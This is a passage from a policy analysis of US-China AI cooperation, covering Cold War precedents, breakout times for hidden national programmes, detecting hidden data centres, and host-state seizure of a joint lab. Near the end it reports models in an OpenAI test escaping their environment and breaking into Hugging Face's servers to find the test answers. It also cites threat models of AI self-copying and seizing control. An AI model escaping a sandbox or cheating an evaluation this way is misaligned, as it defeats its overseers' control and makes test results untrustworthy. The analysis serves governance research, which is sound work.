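### Cases closer to military power

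During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials shared some knowledge that made a rival's nuclear weapons safer or easier to check without making them more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on testing.

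American and Russian cooperation went much further in the 1990s. Congress voted in 1991 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together to install fences, detectors and accounting systems at Russian nuclear sites. Under a deal signed in 1993, Russia also diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel for about $17 billion.

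This shows that rivals can cooperate on something of great military importance, but it is not an exception to the rule about pooling, because the United States was paying to secure or remove Russian material and the two countries did not build weapons together. Russia kept American teams out of the plants where it assembled warheads. It accepted foreign help largely because it could not pay its guards and scientists. As Russia recovered, it wanted the help less, and in December 2014, months after annexing Crimea, it told Washington that it was ending most of the joint work.

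Germany and the Soviet Union came closer to pooling military technology in the 1920s. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks or warplanes, so from 1925 it secretly trained pilots and tested aircraft at Lipetsk, south of Moscow. The two armies also ran a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing chemical weapons. Both learned a good deal about weapons they would use against each other from 1941. But they cooperated at a time when Germany had lost a war, the Soviet Union was recovering from one, and both saw Poland as a more immediate enemy than each other. The cooperation ended in 1933, the year Hitler took power.

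The European Coal and Steel Community comes closest to a counter-example. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to place their coal and steel industries, which any major war would depend on, under a common authority that could set production quotas and fine companies that broke its rules. France had fought Germany three times in 70 years. Its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, said the plan would make another war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

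West Germany, however, was a defeated and partly occupied country, and membership offered it an escape from the Allies' controls on its industry. American troops also protected both countries. This case would nearly refute the rule if the test did not exclude losers of recent wars. But even then, the authority regulated mines and steelworks that companies still owned, so it resembled common limits on AI developers more than a joint laboratory.

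France's motive is more encouraging for pooling. The United States and Britain were already loosening their limits on German steel, so France expected to lose its advantage and preferred to trade it for a share of control. An American president who thought chip controls were about to fail might reason the same way.

### What rivals could share in AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical AI safety research rival states could share with little danger to either. They considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI in general, help one rival more than the other, expose other national secrets, or let a partner do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw.

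| Area of research | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up or get ahead | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of verifying claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
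| Methods of testing models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on. Writing protocols mostly means recording what both sides already know, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which the US-Chinese channel of September 2026 still lacks. Verification researchers look for ways to confirm a claim, such as how much compute a developer used for training, without revealing more than necessary. A partner could hide a way to cheat in the verification tools, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

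Testing is harder to share because researchers try to get the best performance from a model, and the techniques they use can make it more useful. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks. Tests for biological or cyber weapons can also require secret knowledge. A partner could use shared computers for something else, though other members would be more likely to notice than if it used its own.

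These ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' judgements, based on reasoning and examples, and they do not account for the benefits of each area. Their study covers only safety research. A joint laboratory like OpenSeek would do badly by their standards because it would advance frontier AI and deliberately help the trailing state catch up. The closest arrangement they discuss is an international computing cluster for safety research, which belongs to one of the two harder areas.

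Researchers cooperate much more than governments do. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of Americans' foreign co-authors and kept that place through 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Companies have also worked across the border. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory developed residual networks, a way to train much deeper neural networks, and researchers around the world adopted the method.

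That example counts against a simple version of the sceptics' rule, because the work in Beijing advanced AI everywhere, including in both countries' armed forces. But an American company ran the laboratory and published the method, and governments did not yet treat such research as a matter of national security.

More recent contacts have produced less sensitive results. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by a recent graduate, describes twelve rounds of talks since 2019 between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University. Private foundations paid for the talks, which continued through a pandemic and two changes of U.S. president. Their most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms. The essay argues that such exchanges prepare the ground for official agreements but concedes that American policymakers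 seldom use them.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

None of these cases meets all four conditions, but there are too few of them to establish a general rule. The United States offered to share control of atomic energy in 1946 and missile defences in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union proposed a joint fleet to China in 1958. All three offers failed. If each had a 50% chance of success, all three would still fail one time in eight. The trailing states also had good reasons to distrust the terms, so offers with more trustworthy terms might have had a better chance.

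Frontier AI differs from all the earlier technologies because it is a commercial product, a research tool and a weapon at the same time. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union could share a docking system and keep their rockets secret. A model can't be divided that way, since the same weights can write commercial software, help design the next model and find vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks. Verification tools and incident definitions are probably the nearest equivalents to the docking system, because states can share them without sharing their models.

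AI's commercial value could also encourage pooling. ITER's members have waited decades for a return, while members of an AI laboratory could use its models within months, which would give them an immediate reason to stay. However, the space station held together partly because neither side's half could work alone, whereas a state that left an AI laboratory with a copy of the weights would have a complete model.

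The earlier projects were also slow by the standards of AI. Apollo-Soyuz took five years from Soviet acceptance to flight, the station took five years from the agreement with Russia to the first module, and ITER took 21 years from the Geneva summit to its treaty. A merger of existing laboratories could begin sooner, because the data centres and models already exist. But the best public Chinese models are only four to eight months behind the American ones, so even a year of negotiation could change what each side had to offer.

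## National programmes kept in reserve and seizure by the host state

Even if the United States and China signed a deal before the balance between them changed, it could still fail later if a member built a better model outside the joint laboratory or if the country hosting the laboratory's data centres seized them.

### Why each side would keep a reserve

A reserve programme is a national AI effort that a state keeps alongside a joint project as insurance. It doesn't have to be secret. If OpenAI and DeepSeek merged and the merger went wrong, the US and Chinese governments could each fall back on their country's other AI companies.

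Both governments would have good reasons to keep a national programme in reserve. The partner might cheat, a new president might withdraw, or the joint laboratory might be slow and badly run. The armed forces would also want models that the other country's engineers had never worked on.

Keeping a national programme in reserve as insurance weakens the deal. Each state would be tempted to keep its best researchers at home, which would make the joint laboratory slower and easier to overtake. A state with a strong national programme would also lose less if the deal collapsed, so it could more easily risk cheating. Its partner would struggle to tell whether the programme was insurance or an attempt to get ahead, because both require the same chips and people, so it would probably enlarge its own reserve.

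Negotiators would also have trouble agreeing on a fair size for the reserves. On Epoch AI's figures, if each country kept back a fifth of its chips, the American reserve would hold about 14% of the world's compute, more than China's total of 10%. If each instead kept back 5% of the world's compute, China would keep half its chips and the United States only 7%.

A reserve can also help a deal last. A state with a working national laboratory could resume the race soon after it caught its partner cheating, so the partner would gain less by cheating. Ideally, the reserve would therefore be large enough for the state to restart its own programme but too small for it to win the race.

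### Secret and open reserves

The best-known secret programme to break a treaty is the Soviet Union's work on germ weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or produce them. Over the next two years it expanded its work and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had long been suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

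Richard Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, once deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons agency Biopreparat, later said he had been convinced that the Americans were still running one in secret. A government can therefore cheat partly because it wrongly believes the other side is cheating.

The convention had no inspectors, so the case is weak evidence of how well an inspected deal would work. It is more relevant to the hope that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. Tens of thousands of people worked on germ weapons, and 17 years passed before one of them revealed the programme's size.

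The members of ITER run their national fusion programmes openly. South Korea and China have experimental reactors, and China plans to finish another, called BEST, in 2027, 12 years before ITER is due to run on its full fuel. The ITER treaty allows this, and the national laboratories help members use what they learn from the joint project. But a government that expects results sooner at home has less reason to hurry the joint project. Other members can tolerate that in fusion because the first country with a working power plant could not use it to disarm them, but they would find an equally open national AI programme much more threatening.

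### How long a breakout would take

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to build a bomb after deciding to break its promises. The AI equivalent is how long a national programme would need to train a frontier model. This is the total number of operations in the training run divided by the number of operations the programme's chips can perform per second.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models, would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 29 days. Each chip can in principle perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so this estimate assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, or 4 × 10¹⁹ in total. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 290 days.

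Smaller programmes are slower but easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that data centres stand out from other buildings mainly because of their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive in smaller centres.

| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
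| 10,000 | About 10 months | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 79 years | A 12-metre container |

If the two governments wanted a year's warning before either could train such a model, each national programme could have at most about 7,900 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including those it rents remotely, so the limit would be under 0.3% of that. American companies would need many more chips to run models for their customers, and inspectors would have to check constantly that nobody was using those chips for training.

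The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 7,900 chips would have to drop to about 2,600 after one year and 900 after two. A permitted programme of that size could keep some researchers in practice but could not preserve a national AI industry, which is much of what a government would want from a reserve programme.

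### What the calculation leaves out

Developers run many experiments before they commit to a large training run, and some runs fail. A programme that started from nothing would need good training data and more compute than the calculation suggests. But its staff might have learned the best methods at the joint laboratory, and they could use the shared model to generate data, so inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, some of them meant to expose covert projects.

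A state that had the shared model's weights would not need to train a model from scratch. A hundred H100s, which would fit in the 12-metre container, could in 29 days reach the 10²³ operations at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban further training of an existing model. A member might hold the weights legally or steal them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or secret methods was among the most common moves in its games, and that the victims often found out only near the end of the game.

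However, 10²⁶ operations would only match the models of 2026, and a joint laboratory could go far beyond them. Epoch AI estimates that a single American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents and perform around 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, 3,000 times as many as in the example. A hidden programme with 10,000 chips would fall further behind a joint laboratory of that scale every month, and could run relatively few copies of any model it stole. Small reserve programmes are therefore most dangerous when the joint laboratory has slowed down for safety.

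### Finding a hidden programme

Satellites should find most data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They rely on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide data centres, and they do not rule out that a state could disguise ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

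Enough chips are missing to fill such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, which would be more than six times what the 29-day run needs.

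Supplying them with power would be harder. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 megawatts. A state might avoid the public grid by using reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce that much according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

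Teague and colleagues think a state is unlikely to put the chips under the sea, because large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Technicians can't easily replace a cable in a sealed underwater capsule. An underground site or one disguised as a factory is more likely. A state could also spread the work over many small clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as a growing problem for inspectors. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would look like ordinary commercial buildings, though training across them would take longer than training at one site.

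Inspectors would have a much better chance of controlling new chips. Belfield writes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If inspectors could follow every chip from the factory, a state would have to acquire the chips for its hidden programme before the deal took effect. Long public negotiations would give it time to do that.

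### Formal models of hidden racing

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how likely detection must be to deter cheating. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop advancing. Each values the pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other finds out in time, the race resumes and both get 1. If the probability of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement when *p* exceeds about 32%.

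Inspectors could therefore deter cheating without being very good at catching it. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The president in the earlier illustration, who could accept only a 7% chance that China would cheat and win, would have to put the chance of China trying below about 10%.

Gan also finds that the pause becomes harder to sustain over time. Because both countries keep adding chips, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts after two years needs less than six. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the pause last until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the pause from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart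 its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months, which is an argument for keeping a reserve ready.

Goldstein and Salib want to divide compute equally, but in Gan's model that would make a pause of this kind impossible to sustain. The two countries would pay for enough monitoring only if catching up took at least 6.9 months, and a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

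The numbers are illustrative, and the model covers two separate national programmes rather than a joint laboratory. Gan assumes that overtaking the leader is decisive in itself. In his own simulation, a leader that waited the full three years while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can each hide their progress for a fixed time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If the risk of disaster is low, restraint fails no matter how briefly progress can be hidden. If the risk is high enough, restraint can survive no matter how long progress can be hidden, because each company would rather hold back even if it could race unseen. At moderate risk, restraint can survive only if progress can be hidden just briefly. For example,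 if a safe pace is half of full speed and secrets last six months, a company that races in secret gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, likewise finds that a side gains little by continuing while the other stops if detection is fast. Neither result depends on trust. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that when progress is hidden, it always remains possible that both sides will race, since neither wants to slow down alone if it expects the other to race. Good inspections can therefore make cooperation possible, but they don't ensure that the two governments will choose it.

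### Seizure and the answer of 1946

A host state controls the land, power supply and police around a data centre, so it could take over the laboratory without breaking any encryption. It might not need soldiers either. If a joint laboratory were on American soil, the US Commerce Department could shut out Chinese engineers with export controls, as it used against Anthropic's models.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 addressed the same problem, because a government could seize any of the international authority's plants on its territory. The report proposed spreading the plants and stocks of material among states. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs and the seizure would warn them to act, so no state would gain a decisive lead.

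The rule would also have spread dangerous plants to countries that did not yet have them. It would not have protected the Soviet Union during the transition, when the existing plants would still have been in the United States.

### Shares and fuel stores

A partner can keep its shares in a foreign plant and still receive none of its output. In the 1970s Iran, then ruled by the Shah, lent $1 billion towards a uranium enrichment plant in southern France run by the multinational company Eurodif. Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake, with a right to 10% of the enriched uranium. After the revolution of 1979 the new government stopped paying and cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme. When it later asked for uranium, France refused. The two governments settled in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any uranium. Iranian officials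 have since cited such experiences to explain why they want to enrich uranium at home.

The case shows that a half share in OpenSeek might be worth little to China after a serious quarrel if all the data centres were in the United States. France did not simply confiscate the plant, though, and Iran had broken the contract first.

Nuclear fuel banks are meant to reassure countries that depend on foreign suppliers. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns one in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It holds enough for roughly one full load of a large reactor. A country that meets the agency's conditions can buy from the bank if it loses its normal supply for political reasons. Many developing countries were wary of fuel banks because they feared that accepting the fuel would mean giving up the right to make their own.

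Kazakhstan is a safe host partly because it would gain little by seizing the stored uranium, which is not enriched enough for a bomb and which Kazakhstan has no plant to enrich further. A similar bank for AI could hold chips and a copy of the latest weights for any member that its partner had cut off. But uranium keeps for decades, while new generations of AI chips come out every 12 to 18 months, so someone would have to keep restocking the bank. The host would also have a working AI system on its territory that it could seize.

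### Where the chips are, and what survives a seizure

Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 giant sites in operation or under construction in July, of which China had three. DIGITIMES (2026), in *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast*, expects the United States to keep a substantial lead in capacity through 2030.

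Weights are much easier to protect from seizure than chips, because the weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives and a member can keep a copy at home. If American troops occupied the joint laboratory, China would still have the latest model. But it would lose the chips, so it could run fewer copies than the United States and would take longer to train the next version.

If each member kept a copy of the latest weights at home, it could secretly go on training them in a reserve programme, which is much quicker than starting again. If the joint laboratory kept the only copy, a breakout would be slower, but the host state would gain far more by seizing the laboratory. Spreading copies therefore protects weaker partners against the host but makes it harder for the partners to trust one another.

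MacAskill's plan for Forethought is meant to avoid this choice by encrypting the weights and giving each founding member part of the key. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. That would protect stored copies well, but the chips need the decrypted weights whenever they train or run the model, and the host would physically control those chips. In a laboratory with only two owners, each could also lock the other out.

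### Siting the laboratory

Suppose the United States gave a joint laboratory chips equal to 20% of the world's compute. The table starts from Epoch AI's figures and shows each country's share of world compute if the deal broke down and every host kept the chips on its soil.

| Location of the laboratory's chips | United States | China | Neutral host |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the United States | 72% | 10% | – |
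| Half in each country | 62% | 20% | – |
| All in a neutral country | 52% | 10% | 20% |

Putting the laboratory in a neutral country would stop either power from seizing it by decree, but the host would control twice as much compute as China and might be tempted to keep it or sell access to the highest bidder. The site would also need enormous amounts of electricity, as well as protection from attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. The United States and its allies could still cripple the site by refusing to supply new chips.

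Dividing the site between the two countries is closest to the rule of 1946. It would reduce the American advantage after a breakdown from about 7:1 to 3:1, which might still be decisive. For the two countries to end up equal, the United States would have to move chips worth 31% of the world's compute to China, and it could not get them back if the deal failed. Each country could also use its half of the laboratory for a breakout. Even if the laboratory had only 200,000 H100s, each country could seize its half and finish the 10²⁶-operation run 29 days later.

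Forethought's plan would place half the data centres in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. The US government can accept this more easily because the other hosts are its allies.

The data centre's location would matter less if its chips ran only with a licence signed by both governments, valid for perhaps a month at a time. If the host seized the data centre, its partner would refuse to sign the next licence, and the chips would stop when the current one expired. They would stop by default, whereas an off switch would work only if the partner activated it during the crisis.

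The same veto would let either government halt the laboratory during a dispute over Taiwan or trade. Beijing would also have to trust locks in chips that an American company designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied installing any. A host could still copy the weights and run them on older chips, which lack such locks.

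A host could also work out how to break the locks before it seized anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state which had secretly done this could gain a longer lead, because its honest partner would still need time to unlock its own chips. The partner could guard against this by keeping some unlocked chips at home, but that would be another reserve programme.

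## Do leaders fear loss of control enough to change course?

Governments would accept inspectors, shared keys and a rival's veto only if racing frightened them more. Loss of control is the danger most likely to have that effect, because it would hurt the winner of the race as well as the loser. But it favours a joint project only if a leader believes all of the following:

- AI could escape human control.
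- It could do so soon.
- The rival's AI is as dangerous to his country as his own country's AI is.

A leader who doubts that AI could escape human control will see only an ordinary contest for power. A leader who expects that danger only in the 2040s can try to win first and worry about safety afterwards. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so even a danger five years away would fall to a later president.

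Fear of rogue AI gives a leader a reason to race if he believes that only the rival's AI could escape. In the earlier illustration, a leader with an 80% chance of winning and a 10% risk of losing control valued racing at 4 and an honest joint project at 13. If he instead believes that only the rival's AI could escape, and only if the rival wins, racing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (0.9 × −100 + 0.1 × −500) = 52. That is more than the 40 he would get from an equal share in a perfectly safe laboratory.

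Even a leader who held all these beliefs might prefer that both countries slow down, because that would not require him to share model weights. A president's stated worry about losing control is better evidence that he would discuss limits than that he would accept a joint laboratory.

### What Chinese leaders say about control

Xi spoke about the danger most directly on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control", including early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a survey of such statements, includes the speech. It also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would end in a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the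 UN, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

MIRI, which wants a halt to frontier development, compiled the survey to show that China is willing to cooperate. Seven of the 12 entries come from Chinese officials or from documents that the government issued or signed, and of those seven, only Xi's and Zhang's mention AI slipping out of human control. Only scholars mention extinction or existential risk, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. MIRI says that Xue Lan, another leader of China's AI safety institute, shares their concern, but it quotes him only on how "fragmented" existing agreements are. No official in the survey says how soon the danger might arrive.

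Officials in Beijing evidently accept that AI could escape control, and Chinese regulators have gone further than the speeches. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed the risk of AI copying itself, acquiring resources and trying to seize control from people. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Meng Fanzhe (2026), a commentator in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, also cites a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic.

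They do not conclude that China should go slower. In the same July speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, explained that AI needs both because stability alone leads to stagnation and speed alone is reckless. Chen Boliang and Li Minrong (2026), of a provincial institute for the study of Xi's thought, warned about loss of control in *People's Daily*, but in the same article they wrote that AI was increasingly a winner-takes-all field in which a country could lose the initiative through one slow step.

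Chinese security officials seem more worried about political stability than about losing control of AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that the state security minister's September 13 essay, which put threats to political stability first, did not mention human extinction.

Some in the industry think that only American AI poses the worst risks so far. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". People who think only the leading country's AI is dangerous so far have little reason to slow their own development.

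The clearest call for caution in the Party press came from a scientist, Zeng, in a conversation that *People's Daily* (2026) published in January 2026. He said that training on human feedback, the usual way of teaching models to behave, might well fail with superintelligence, and he thought it better to slow down a little and get safety right. A country might not need foreign help to create the first superintelligence, he said, but nobody could make it safe for everyone without global cooperation. The following month China Daily printed extracts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

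### The *Qiushi* article

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* published an article about an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improving AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, the article warns that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

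The article matters because the Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, and officials read it to learn how the leadership thinks. In July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on the journal's website that a growing number of people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong quoted both Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who puts the chance at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. Four months later, the printed journal carried a discussion of human survival. Chinese officials and scholars can now raise the subject with much less risk to their careers.

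The article probably does not reflect a change of policy. The blogger notes that it does not call for slowing down, and that some may read it as the journal's view. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean only a "burst" of intelligence.

The Party press printed other opinions too. On the same day *Qiushi* ran an essay by the philosopher Zhou Guoping (2026), who regards AI as a machine rather than a new species and sees no sign that it can choose between good and evil. In July it had published Wen Ping (2026), who called AI an extension of human labour and intellect. Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in a sister magazine in June that misunderstandings about AI, including panic about machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgement. These articles show that the Party allows a range of views, but not which of them Xi holds.

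Meanwhile, Chinese companies are trying to build AI that improves itself. The same blogger reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". On October 27, less than three weeks before the *Qiushi* article, investors and researchers met in Beijing to discuss self-improving AI as an opportunity for start-ups, according to Guangming Online (2026). The meeting was part of an official talent week in Haidian, the city's main technology district. A rule restricting such work would be much stronger evidence that Beijing had changed its mind than another article.

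### What American leaders say about control

Trump has talked about AI mainly as something to win. In July 2025 he said America had started the AI race and would win it (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025). In January 2026 he said the country was leading China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true because experts measure the lead in months.

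Vance has taken the danger of losing control of AI more seriously than his speeches suggest. In Paris in February 2025 he said hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. But that May he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI may escape control and kill everyone. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if it had to. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He apparently accepts that AI could escape control but considers a Chinese victory a comparable disaster. As in the earlier illustration, a leader who thinks the two outcomes equally bad will prefer pooling only if he sees a much higher risk of losing control.

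Bessent's proposal for incident alerts assumes that an accident in one country could threaten the other. But in public he describes Chinese models as dangerous and the American lead as the defence against them. Chinese officials say much the same about American models. Each government therefore thinks the other's AI is a threat but says much less about the danger from its own. By the calculation above, that combination favours racing.

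### A test in the autumn of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, leaders received about as strong a warning as the AI industry could give them without a disaster. It began with an accident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. According to Zhong, the researchers had loosened the safety restrictions on the models but barred them from the internet. The models broke out of the test environment, worked out that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look for the answers.

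That month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for rules to slow development, according to a New York Times article that Cowhig reproduces on his translation blog. On September 6 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, admitted in an essay that no laboratory had solved monitoring and aligning advanced AI, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported. Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. On September 12 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed.

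Trump refused the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". He also said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would help with the risks. Better evidence of danger might persuade a president who thinks the risks are imaginary, but one who thinks winning would help with them could take it as a reason to hurry.

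Many people in the American AI industry also reason that the United States can't slow down because China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, complains that the people who told him this often admitted at the same time that they weren't experts on China.

Chinese officials and state media dismissed Amodei's proposal as fear-mongering and a ploy, but the Chinese press still reported the warnings about AI. The state-owned Global Times reported that researchers at Anthropic thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and Guancha published a long, alarmed write-up of Pachocki's essay. A Chinese official could easily believe the American researchers and still distrust Amodei's proposal.

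Chinese writers also used the July accident to support arguments they had made before. Zhong blamed it on American policy, which he said left AI to the market and neglected safety. Meng emphasised that Hugging Face's engineers had used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in because the safeguards on closed models blocked their analysis of the attack. He took this as a reason to favour open models. Neither writer suggested that a Chinese laboratory might have the same accident.

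By November both sides were speaking more cautiously. In Shenzhen on November 19 Trump still opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he talked of "joint guardrails", and Reuters reported Bessent's account of an understanding on military decisions. The title of jacquesthibs' article also quotes Trump as saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super." In September he had said the dangers would not happen, so he may have changed his mind, but one short quotation is weak evidence of that.

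| | July to mid-September 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump on the danger | "Things that won't happen" | "Joint guardrails" and "too super" |
| *Qiushi* on the danger | Loss of control is a real risk | AI could threaten human survival |
| Official US-Chinese AI talks | None yet under Trump | One session and a promised incident channel |
| Slowing down | Neither government in favour | Neither government in favour |
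| American chip controls on China | In force | Tighter |
| Joint development | No proposal | No proposal |

The two governments changed what they said and how they communicated, but they changed nothing that would affect the race. These changes may have had little to do with fear. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and wanted agreements to announce, and a promise to talk about AI was one of the easiest to make. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

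### Cuba, Sputnik and Chernobyl

Fear has changed the course of an arms race before. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and Khrushchev already understood that such a war was possible, that it could come soon, and that each country's weapons endangered both.

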